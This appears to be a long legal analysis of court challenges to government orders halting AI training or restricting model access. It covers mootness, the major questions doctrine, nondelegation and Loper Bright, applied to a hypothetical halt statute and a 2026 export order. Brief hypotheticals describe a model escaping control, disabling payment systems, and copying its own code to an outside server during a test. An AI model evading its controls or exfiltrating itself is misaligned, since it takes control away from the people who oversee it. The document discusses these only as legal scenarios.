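If the developer's application had waited ten months, the developer would probably lose a suit over the delay if the agency could show that it was actually working on the application. The example statute has no timetable. The developer's loss is large but economic, and the agency will reply that it is going slowly to protect human welfare. Testing a new kind of model may also be hard to speed up without taking experts off other work. The developer's case would improve with time, because the D.C. Circuit has said that a reasonable time is usually weeks or months, not years.

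*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) poses a further difficulty. An environmental group wanted a court to make a federal agency protect public land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a judge can compel only a specific action that the law requires the agency to take. If the law leaves the substance to the agency, the judge can order it to act but cannot tell it what to decide. The agency in the example might argue that it must allow training only "when it finds" the risk low enough, and that nothing obliges it to make a finding. The developer's best answer is section 555 of the APA, which requires agencies to conclude matters presented to them within a reasonable time. A judge who accepted that answer might give the agency 60 days to decide, but the agency could then refuse, and the developer would have to sue again.

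This route is mostly closed under ECRA, because the exemption covers both section 555 and the APA's remedy for delay. Moloney (2025), who defends the Commerce Department's authority over export restrictions, acknowledges that its listings of foreign companies often involve long delays and limited judicial review. A developer could ask for mandamus, a court order to perform a clear duty. But judges grant it only in extraordinary circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the June letter gave Anthropic no right to a decision by any date.

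### Halts that end before judgment

A dispute must last until the court rules. If the agency lifts the halt first, the developer already has what it asked for and the case normally becomes moot. This can happen even during an appeal. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the State Department dropped its policy of denying an arms maker export licenses while the company's appeal over the policy was pending. The court dismissed the appeal and cancelled the lower court's judgment. It did not decide whether the APA applies to such denials, which would have mattered to every later applicant.

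Under the voluntary cessation exception, a defendant can't escape judgment by stopping the disputed conduct after a lawsuit begins while remaining free to resume it. The case continues unless it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. The Supreme Court held the government to that standard in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The FBI had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on based on current information, but this did not rule out listing him again for the same kind of conduct, so his case continued. A developer would rely heavily on this ruling if officials lifted a halt and kept the right to reimpose it, as Lutnick did on June 30.

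The D.C. Circuit has been more generous to agencies. *Ange Samma v. DOD* (2025) concerned a military policy that delayed citizenship for noncitizen soldiers. The soldiers won in the lower court, and the Defense Department then withdrew the policy during its appeal. For three years it reported that it was considering a replacement. The department wanted the appeal to go ahead, but the judges declared the case moot because they saw no sign that it had acted to avoid a ruling, and they vacated the soldiers' judgment. A developer could therefore defeat a halt in the district court and then have that judgment vacated if the agency withdrew the order on appeal.

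Another exception covers disputes that are too short to finish in court and likely to recur between the same parties. The Supreme Court treated two years as too short in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), so most halts would meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, since a later halt might concern a different model, danger or company. The June order lasted 18 days, less time than the government normally gets to answer a lawsuit. A challenge to a halt that short will rarely reach judgment, although a judge could rule on interim relief within days.

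Mootness hurts opponents of decision B more than it hurts developers, because a developer whose case becomes moot has usually received permission to train. If a safety group sues over permission for a single training run and the run finishes first, the government can argue that no court order will undo it. The group might keep the case going by asking the court to block the finished model's release, but only if the agency's decision also covered release.

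### Is review tilted toward resumption?

Safety advocates can fairly complain that these rules subject an agency's refusal to lift a halt to more scrutiny than a decision to lift one. A well-funded company can challenge a wrongful refusal in court the next day, but perhaps nobody can challenge a decision that wrongly lifts a halt. Officials who expect lawsuits only over refusals have a reason to justify those carefully and worry less about decisions to lift.

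The usual reply is that a halt binds only the developer. It stops a company, under threat of penalties, from doing something otherwise lawful, and anyone in that position has a strong and long-established claim to be heard by a judge. People who think the agency is too lenient can take their case to the agency, Congress and the voters. In *Alliance*, the Supreme Court added that without a standing requirement, almost any citizen could challenge almost any policy, and judges would be supervising the whole government.

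This is a good argument for hearing the developer but a weaker one for leaving a grant unreviewed, because developers can also lobby Congress and the agency, generally with more money. The doctrine also suits catastrophic risk badly, because a danger spread thinly over millions of people may be enormous in total and still give none of them an injury that a court will recognize.

The imbalance is smaller in practice than standing law alone would suggest. The halt normally stays in force while the developer waits for an answer or a judgment, and ECRA's exemption hurts the company under the order most. A party that can sue may also still lose. Congress could reduce the imbalance by giving states and injured residents a right to join resumption proceedings and challenge the result, but it can't grant standing to people without a concrete injury.

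## Whether existing law lets an agency halt AI: the major questions doctrine

Without a halt law, an agency that stops AI work today must rely on an older statute. The major questions doctrine makes that difficult because, for a decision of vast economic or political significance, the agency must show clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of broad language.

A judge ordinarily looks for the best reading of a statute, and the agency wins if that reading is its own. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can lose with a reading that would normally have won. Justice Kavanaugh described the typical case in his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about emergency tariffs. The statute is general and doesn't mention the major power that the government claims, but its words would ordinarily cover that power. If the words don't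 cover the power even on an ordinary reading, the judge doesn't need the doctrine.

The nondelegation doctrine separately limits how much power Congress may give away. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress alone, so Congress must provide some guidance when it leaves a decision to an agency. If a court finds too little guidance, it strikes down the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, the court leaves the statute in force and holds only that the agency can't use it to halt AI. Congress can then grant that power in plainer words.

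### Three losses and a win for the government

*Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) concerned a ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed in most of the country during the COVID-19 pandemic. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that allows regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. Those words arguably covered the ban, because evicted tenants often move in with other people and may infect them. The Supreme Court still let a ruling against the ban take effect. A public health agency was regulating landlords, which it had never done on anything like this scale, and the law's examples of permitted measures included fumigation and pest extermination. Congress had also set aside nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which the Court treated as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact.

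*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) power to shift electricity generation away from coal. The EPA sets emission limits for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction." It had usually based those limits on what a plant could do to run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included moving generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The phrase could be read that way, because closing coal plants does reduce emissions. But the EPA had found this power in a little-used part of an old law, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program itself. The Court held that the EPA needed clearer authorization from Congress for a decision of that size.

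*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student loan case, concerned a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in national emergencies. Earlier education secretaries had used it for minor changes such as easing paperwork. The government argued that the law existed to allow a flexible response to unforeseen emergencies. The Court rejected that argument, which makes it harder for an agency to use an old emergency law against a new danger from AI.

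The government can win even if the statute does not explicitly mention the power it claims. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of health care workers under a general power to set safety requirements for health care facilities. On the same day, it blocked a vaccine-or-test rule that the workplace safety agency had imposed on 84 million Americans. The outcomes differed partly because infection control is a normal subject for the regulator of hospitals.

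Justices who apply the doctrine usually consider four clues:

- whether the agency has suddenly found a new power in an old statute;
- how the agency itself read the statute in the past;
- whether the decision falls within the agency's expertise;
- whether the government relies on vague or minor language.

Justice Gorsuch cautioned in *Learning Resources* that these are not a complete checklist, and that an agency may do well on one of them and still lose.

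### The emergency tariff case

*Learning Resources* was a challenge to tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other things. Trump relied on those two words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

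Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's half century. He added that when Congress lets Presidents set tariffs, it says so explicitly and usually limits the rate, duration or procedure. The government had said that trade deals reached because of the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion, far more than the sums in the earlier cases.

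Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the key provision, which combine into 99 permitted actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so she thought it very unlikely that "regulate importation" does. Jackson also relied on congressional reports from 1941 and 1977, which describe a power to freeze and control foreign property.

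Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They accepted that the tariffs were a major question but found that Congress had clearly authorized them, mainly because President Nixon had relied on identical statutory words to defend a 10% tariff in court a few years before Congress passed IEEPA.

The government asked for two exceptions that would also matter in an AI case, the first for emergency statutes. Roberts refused it, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. He feared that Presidents would declare emergencies to gain powers.

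The second exception was for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected it for tariffs because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, but he left open whether it applies to other powers. Gorsuch would ask whether the President has his own constitutional authority over the subject, such as command of the armed forces. If so, the doctrine may apply with less force. The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs statutes at all.

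Only three justices joined those passages, so they do not bind lower courts, although *Nebraska* remains precedent against an emergency exception. Six justices accept the doctrine in some form for domestic matters, which is enough to defeat a purely domestic AI halt under an old law. If the government used a national security statute, the developer might not get five votes for the doctrine. The developer would be wise to argue also that the statute's ordinary meaning does not cover the halt, since that could persuade Kagan's group.

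### Critics and defenders

Critics of the doctrine say that it lets judges override Congress, and Tucker (2026), in *SCOTUS Strikes Down Trump's Tariffs*, calls it deregulatory. Kagan objected in *West Virginia*, and again in *Learning Resources*, that Congress sometimes grants broad powers deliberately because it can't foresee future problems and lacks the expertise to deal with them in detail. If judges then demand more specific words, they cancel Congress's choice. This objection applies well to AI. Nobody drafting a technology law in 2018 could have described the models of 2026, and Congress may not agree on a new law before the next dangerous incident.

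Gorsuch replied that the doctrine protects Congress from officials who stretch old laws. He traced it to older rules about people who act on someone else's behalf. In an English case of 1786, a knife makers' company had broad power to regulate its members, but the judges would not let it seize a member's badly made forks without express authority from Parliament. Gorsuch also pointed out that it is hard for Congress to take a power back because the President can veto the repeal. If a court held that the Commerce Department could shut down any AI model under export law, Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to undo that ruling against the President's wishes.

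Barrett accepts the doctrine only as a way of reading words in context. She has compared an agency to a babysitter who is told to make sure the children have fun and takes them to an amusement park for two days. Most parents would think the babysitter had gone too far, even though the trip fit the literal instruction. Barrett objects to Gorsuch's stricter version, under which a judge might reject the most natural reading of a law because Congress ought to decide the question. Her vote could matter if an old statute, read naturally, covers an AI halt.

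### The argument against a halt under an old statute

A developer would argue that the halt is a matter of vast significance, that the statute does not clearly authorize it, and that no exception applies.

A ban on all training above a compute threshold would easily satisfy the first premise. A letter to one company is a closer case. The June 2026 order covered two models and lasted 18 days, so the government could call it a routine licensing decision. The developer would answer that judges should look at the whole power the government claims, as Roberts did when he considered a power to impose tariffs on any product, at any rate and for any length of time. By that measure, Commerce claimed in the June order that it can take any frontier model away from its foreign users at once. In a congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo similarly described the order as a significant new use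 of export controls with implications for the wider US AI industry. The developer probably has the better argument.

On the second premise, the government would argue that Congress can cover a technology without naming it. Kavanaugh said the doctrine doesn't require particular words, and Gorsuch agreed that "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff." So a law that let an agency "suspend the operation of dangerous computer systems" would probably cover an AI model, but a power to "regulate technology" probably would not, because that phrase could mean almost anything.

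The third premise is the most doubtful. The government would describe a halt as a national security measure, and Kavanaugh has written that Congress normally intends to give the President flexibility there. But almost any AI rule has some connection to national security, so an exception that broad could leave little of the doctrine. Gorsuch's approach would require the government to identify a presidential power that the halt helps to carry out. That is easier for an order keeping a model from a foreign army than for one stopping an American company from training a model in Texas.

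### Export controls, emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the government its best case. The law is recent and expressly covers emerging technologies, and the Commerce Department has long restricted technology with military uses. But Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the June order an unprecedented application of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

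How well export control law fits depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest case, since they are technology that someone could send abroad. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. The government could also argue that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That might justify blocking those outputs, but a ban on all foreign use would require proof that the developer's filters don't work. It is much less clear that remote use is itself an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A challenger would certainly cite that vote, although one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

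Legion LegalTech's lawsuit claimed that the order exceeded ECRA. It also argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The major questions doctrine could have strengthened both claims by requiring the government to show clear authority.

Because of ECRA's exemption from the APA, Legion would still have had to show that the order violated a clear prohibition. Any doubt about the law helps the agency under that test but hurts it under the major questions doctrine, and it is uncertain how a judge would combine the two. A challenger could point out that the Court ruled against the tariffs in *Learning Resources* without looking for a specific prohibition.

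Export controls would not support a halt on training within the United States. A company that trains a model at home, with American staff, and keeps the weights on its own servers is not exporting anything. The controls could at most slow the work by excluding foreign researchers.

IEEPA may be more promising because its list of powers includes "prohibit" and "block," so the gap that defeated the tariffs would not matter to an order banning a transaction. Presidents have regularly used IEEPA for such bans, and even Kagan's narrow reading leaves room for import quotas. But the threat must come at least largely from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. An order against selling model access to a hostile government could meet both conditions. A loss-of-control incident at an American laboratory would not be a foreign threat, even if the laboratory had foreign investors. IEEPA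 also exempts the exchange of informational materials. That exemption helped TikTok and its users block restrictions on the app in 2020, and developers might claim that it also covers a chatbot's answers.

The Defense Production Act is the weakest basis of the three. It lets the President put defense contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The government might try to use the allocation power to divert computing power from a training run, but Congress wrote the law to get things produced, and an order whose only purpose was to prevent production would be a new use of a statute from 1950. The law also restricts using the allocation power to control civilian markets. President Biden's 2023 demand for reports from AI developers relied on a separate power to collect information, so it is a poor precedent for a ban. Most of the act's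 powers expire unless Congress renews them.

### When Congress has authorized the halt

Under the example statute, the agency "may suspend the training of AI models above a set compute threshold." A court could hardly say that Congress had hidden this power in vague language. A developer could still argue that the event was not a loss-of-control incident, but that would usually be an ordinary dispute about what that term means.

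The doctrine could apply again if the agency used the statute for something much larger. An agency that sets the threshold itself might, for example, lower it until it covers thousands of small companies and university laboratories. The closest precedent is *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), in which the Court refused to let the EPA extend a permit program for large polluters to millions of small sources, including churches and schools. An agency might also attach so many permanent conditions to resumption that a temporary suspension became a licensing system for the industry. The statute doesn't provide for such a system, and a developer could argue that the agency was claiming a major new power.

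Challengers can also use the doctrine against an agency that relaxes a law. The Federal Communications Commission relied on its power to "modify" rate-filing requirements when it freed most long-distance telephone companies from them. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Court held that "modify" did not permit such a fundamental change. *Nebraska* also concerned a decision that released people from an obligation. If Congress banned large training runs itself and let an agency "waive or modify" the details, a state with standing could use both cases against an agency that waived the entire ban.

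The same argument would be weak against decision B, the grant of permission under the example statute. Permission to train may have enormous consequences, but Congress expressly told the agency to let training resume once it finds the risk acceptably low. The safety group and the state would do better to challenge that finding. If the agency lifted the halt for the whole industry without making any finding, they might have a major questions argument, but they wouldn't need it, because the agency would have violated the plain words of the statute.

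### A halt law that gives too little guidance

A law that clearly authorizes a halt can still be challenged as an excessive delegation. A developer facing a refusal (decision A) might argue that "acceptably low" lets the agency choose any level of risk, and so lets it in effect make the law. If the court agreed, it would strike down the power behind the halt, which would end the halt.

The leading recent decision is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone and internet carriers must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no maximum and told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for these subsidies. The group Consumers' Research argued that this gave the FCC an unlimited power to tax.

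The Court upheld the law, 6–3. Kagan's majority opinion applied the usual test of whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress must make the general policy and the limits of the agency's power clear, and must give more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy. Kagan read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, because twice the necessary amount would be excessive. The rest of the statute made the word more definite by specifying who should benefit and what kinds of service the FCC could subsidize.

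The example statute meets part of this test. Its policy is to prevent catastrophic harm, and its limits include the triggering incident, the compute threshold and the duty to let training resume. But "acceptably low" is harder to measure than "sufficient," because the acceptable chance of a catastrophe depends largely on values, while an accountant can estimate what a subsidy program costs. The statute also lacks the surrounding definitions that helped the FCC, even though a halt on frontier training could affect the whole economy.

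The statute would probably survive a nondelegation challenge anyway. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Kavanaugh added in his concurrence in that case that the doctrine has even less force in national security. A developer would need to persuade the Court to apply the doctrine more strictly, which is possible. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down another law. Lower courts may also develop the idea that broader powers need more guidance from Congress, according to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

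Thomas's vote could be particularly hard for the government to win. In *Learning Resources* he argued that Congress may freely delegate power over foreign trade, but not the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. Under that view, a domestic training ban would probably be a forbidden delegation if Congress left its terms too open.

Congress could reduce both risks by explicitly authorizing the agency to halt AI and listing what it must consider before lifting a halt. The law could still allow for new technology. The statute in *Consumers' Research* describes the services the FCC may subsidize as "evolving" and lets the agency revise them as technology advances. The Court accepted this because the criteria for choosing the services stayed the same. An AI law could similarly let the agency update its compute threshold and safety tests while Congress fixed the kinds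 of harm they must address.

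## Who decides what the halt law means after Loper Bright

Even if Congress plainly authorizes an agency to halt AI training, the agency and a developer can disagree about what the law means. The example statute doesn't define "catastrophic harm" or "acceptably low," and a developer that wants to resume training will read both phrases differently from an agency that has refused permission. Since *Loper Bright*, the judge usually settles such disagreements.

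### From Chevron to Loper Bright

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources," and the EPA had chosen to treat a whole plant as one source, as if a bubble covered it. A company could then add equipment without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Court upheld the EPA's reading using a test with two steps:

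1. The judge asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If Congress's intent was clear, the judge followed it.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the law differently.

The theory was that Congress left ambiguities for the agency to resolve. An agency could also change its reading later, and courts had to accept the new one if it too was permissible.

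The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*. Family herring-fishing businesses had challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for the observers the government required on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not specify who paid for them in the herring fishery. A federal appeals court found that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency, and the businesses appealed.

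Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." He rejected the theory that Congress leaves gaps for agencies to fill, because Congress may leave a law ambiguous by accident or without having thought of the question. He wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find with the same tools they use in any other case, and that no other reading is permissible.

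An agency can still try to persuade the judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), its view carries more weight if it studied the question thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent. Roberts added that an agency's reading is especially useful if it dates from about the time Congress passed the law, or if it depends on facts within the agency's expertise. In the example, a judge would take the agency's definition of "catastrophic harm" seriously if the agency wrote it carefully, published it soon after the halt law passed and has followed it since. A definition that first appeared in the letter refusing a developer's application would carry much less weight.

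Under *Loper Bright*, the best reading of a statute may also be that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress can do this expressly, as in a labor law that exempts certain companions for elderly people "as such terms are defined" by the Labor Secretary's regulations. It can also do this by leaving an agency to fill in the details of a program, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it.

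Courts must still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices after *Loper Bright* because, as Roberts pointed out, section 706 itself requires it. If the agency concludes from test results that a model has a 1 in 500 chance of evading its controls, the judge will not substitute another estimate.

### Does "catastrophic harm" include economic loss?

Suppose the agency refuses a developer's application (decision A) because the new model might escape control and disable payment systems. The agency expects losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars but few deaths. The developer argues that such harm is not "catastrophic harm" and that the agency therefore had no authority to consider it.

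The meaning of "catastrophic" is a question of law for the judge. The developer would argue that a law about AI systems escaping control is aimed at mass death or something close to it. The agency would answer that people routinely call a financial collapse catastrophic, and that Congress could have written "loss of life" if it had meant only that. The judge would also look at the rest of the statute, which lets a halt begin only after a loss-of-control incident. Congress was therefore probably concerned with damage that AI systems do when they act against people's intentions. That reading would cover damage to the payment systems but not layoffs at companies that adopt AI. This middle reading seems the most natural, though a judge could reasonably choose either of the others.

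Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won with any of the three readings. Now whether the refusal stands depends on which reading the judge thinks best. If that reading excludes economic loss, the agency must decide again without counting it, and may still refuse if it can point to a risk to life. If the reading includes economic loss, the developer has to challenge the agency's evidence instead.

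The ruling would also bind later administrations, because once the Supreme Court has settled the best reading, only Congress can change it. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could have narrowed the definition to help it lift the halt, and a later one could have widened it again.

### Is "acceptably low" for the judge or the agency?

The developer would like the judge to treat "acceptably low" as a legal standard too. The judge would then decide how much risk the law tolerates and could rule that the developer's model already meets the standard. But a judge can't get a number from dictionaries and statutory context, and would be making policy by choosing one.

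The agency would argue that Congress delegated the choice. Its best evidence is the phrase "when it finds," combined with a word about as flexible as "appropriate." One of Roberts's examples of delegation is a very similar law, which directs the EPA to regulate power plants if it "finds such regulation is appropriate and necessary." But even under that law, the EPA lost *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) because it had treated cost as irrelevant to whether regulation was appropriate. A developer could likewise argue that the agency can't call a risk unacceptable without considering what the halt costs.

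A court would probably treat the phrase as partly a legal question and partly a factual one. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that requires agencies to write a "detailed" report on the environmental effects of major projects. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) explains that, under Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, the judge decides what "detailed" means, but whether a particular report is detailed enough is largely a factual judgment for the agency. For the example statute, a judge might decide that "low" does not mean zero, that the agency may consider the cost of the halt, and that the test concerns this developer's training run rather than the whole industry. Within those limits, the agency would decide whether the risk was acceptable.

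The three approaches can produce different results in decision A. If the agency refused because the developer had not proved that the risk was zero, it would probably lose under all three. If it refused because it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and considered that too high, a judge who treated "acceptably low" as a purely legal standard could disagree and rule that the agency must let training resume. Under the other two approaches, the agency would probably win if it had explained its choice.

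### Applying a legal term to agreed facts

Some disputes raise what lawyers call mixed questions of law and fact. For example, everyone might agree that a model copied part of its own code to an outside server during a test, and that the engineers running the test had half expected it to try. Deciding whether this was a "loss-of-control incident" would still require applying a legal term to those facts, and the halt could depend on the answer.

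The Supreme Court has never been consistent about who decides mixed questions. In 1944 it deferred to a labor board's decision that newsboys were "employees." The same year it refused to defer to a price regulator's decision that a warehouse was not a "public utility." *Loper Bright* discusses both cases without giving a clear rule.

In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, an asylum seeker and his family argued that the threats and violence they had suffered amounted to "persecution." Six federal appeals courts had been deciding such questions afresh and five had been deferring to the immigration authorities, according to *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access* (Valdez, 2026). In March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the five that deferred, relying on a 1992 precedent and the history of the immigration statute (Dallas, 2026, *Court unanimously sides with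 government in immigration dispute*).

The family argued that *Loper Bright* required a fresh decision. The Court answered in a footnote that *Loper Bright* does not apply when a statute mandates deferential review. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) points out that this leaves the issue open for statutes without such a provision. The example statute has none, so the developer could still ask the judge to decide afresh whether the copied code was a loss-of-control incident.

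### How different wording would move the decision

Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing its words carefully. Each version below would replace the example statute's test for resumption.

| Wording | Who would mainly decide | What the developer would argue against a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Training resumes when the yearly risk of an event killing 1,000 people is below 1 in 10,000 | Congress sets the limit and the agency estimates the risk | The agency's estimate is unreasonable |
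| Training resumes when the risk is acceptably low | The court has a stronger claim to set the standard, because the agency's finding is no longer part of the test | The risk meets the best reading of the standard |
| Training resumes when the agency finds the risk acceptably low (the example) | The court sets the limits and the agency probably chooses within them | The agency crossed a legal limit or reasoned badly |
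| Training resumes when the risk is acceptably low, as the agency defines that term by regulation | The agency | The definition is unreasonable or the agency did not follow it |
| The example's wording, plus a clause making the agency's finding conclusive unless no reasonable person could agree | The agency, including on how the standard applies to the facts | No reasonable person could agree |

A numerical limit on risk may leave the agency more power than it appears to. Nobody can currently measure the risk of an AI catastrophe as precisely as such a limit would require, so the parties would argue about the agency's estimate rather than the limit, and courts defer to agencies on estimates.

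Giving the agency more discretion could also shorten a halt. An agency that can define "acceptably low" itself can set the limit high enough to let training resume, and a safety group challenging decision B would find it harder to win. Developers who expect a sympathetic administration may prefer such a law, but that law would be more open to the claim that Congress gave away too much of its power.

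### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The June 2026 order raised a question of interpretation. When a foreign user prompted Claude Fable 5, the user received an answer, but the model itself stayed on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department's order could cover that user only if this exchange counted as an "export" or "release."

Under the department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule was written for cases such as an engineer showing controlled designs to a foreign colleague.

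The Harvard Law Review essay on the order makes a strong case that ordinary use of a model is not a release. When the department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology and that potential access is not enough. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user is in much the same position as a cloud customer, since the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

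One answer is that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. But the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make a software download a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat one.

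The government's argument that some answers are themselves controlled technology is stronger. The regulations define "technology" by its content, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it makes no difference whether a person or a model produced the information. On this view the developer is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. An exemption for published information would not always protect the developer, since a reply to one user is not a publication and may combine facts in a way no published source does.

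The article also describes tests that the Law Reform Institute ran with an export-control expert. The testers asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment. Without a jailbreak, every model produced information in at least one category that the State Department's separate arms-export rules would probably control. Nobody built the items to check that the information was correct. The result supports treating some answers as exports, but Commerce's letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled answers.

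Loveless puts the government's case more broadly in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern. That may be a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but it doesn't explain how a user who receives only an answer has received the model. The challenger has the better reading of the existing text for ordinary users, though the government's position is much stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

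Under *Chevron*, this debate would have mattered less. The department could have taken public comments and issued a regulation defining remote use of a frontier model as an export. A judge who found the statute ambiguous would then have asked only whether that definition was permissible, and the department's different position in 2016 would not have ruled it out. The June letter alone would probably not have earned that deference, because the Supreme Court had largely limited *Chevron* to decisions made through formal hearings and regulations issued after public comment. Today the same regulation would need to match the judge's own reading of the statute, unless the government could show that Congress had left the definition to the department. The change of position since 2016 would also make the regulation less persuasive under *Skidmore*.

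The government might still get some deference on the meaning of "release," because the department's own regulations define that term. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts can defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulation if the wording is genuinely ambiguous. But the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment, and an unexplained letter would be hard to describe that way.

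*Loper Bright* interprets section 706 of the APA, and ECRA's exemption covers that section too. Legion LegalTech might therefore have had the better reading of "export" and still lost. Prosecuting a developer who ignored such a letter could be a more direct test, because the court would have to decide whether the developer had exported anything.

### How much has Loper Bright changed?

Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had given itself "exclusive power over every open issue" about the meaning of regulatory law, however technical. Mulvey, who represented the fishermen in *Loper Bright*, and Pepson also see a large change, but welcome it. They emphasize a sentence in *Seven County* stating that courts review an agency's reading of a statute de novo, meaning afresh. They want judges to give weight mainly to agency readings that are old and consistent. They criticize a Ninth Circuit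 ruling, *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), for starting with the agency's view instead of the statute, an approach that a dissenting judge in that court called "Chevron deference by another name."

In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, Desai expects the decision to have little practical effect and reads it mainly as a declaration that courts have the final word on law. The opinion identifies no agency interpretation that courts had wrongly upheld under *Chevron*. Agencies still know more than judges about technical subjects, and courts and the lawyers who bring these cases have limited time. Many disputes that judges used to resolve through *Chevron* can now come out the same way through *Skidmore*, delegation or deference on mixed questions.

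Sohoni, in *Chevron’s Legacy*, sees the law as less settled and compares *Loper Bright* to the rope in a tug-of-war. The outcome depends largely on how readily judges find that Congress has delegated a decision. Sohoni notes that none of the statutes the Court cited as delegations uses a special formula to delegate. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* objects that judges could avoid hard questions of interpretation by claiming to find a delegation that Congress never wrote down. A judge who agreed would be less willing to let the agency decide what "acceptably low" means. Sohoni also cites a guess by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who would be surprised if courts struck down only 3 or 4 percent more agency actions than before, and shocked if they struck down 30 or 40 percent more.

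Both sides can cite the Supreme Court's later rulings. In *Seven County*, the Court confirmed that judges decide questions of law afresh, but it upheld the agency's report and called deference the central principle in environmental review cases. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, notes that this deference fits oddly with the Court's hostility to agency power elsewhere. In *Urias-Orellana*, the Court then required deference on a mixed question of law and fact, in a field where many judges had refused it.

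In the example statute, *Loper Bright* probably makes a large difference for "catastrophic harm" and a modest one for "acceptably low." Under *Chevron*, the agency could have chosen among several definitions of the harm, but it no longer can. Choosing an acceptable level of risk, however, looks enough like a task delegated to the agency that it would keep most of its freedom there.

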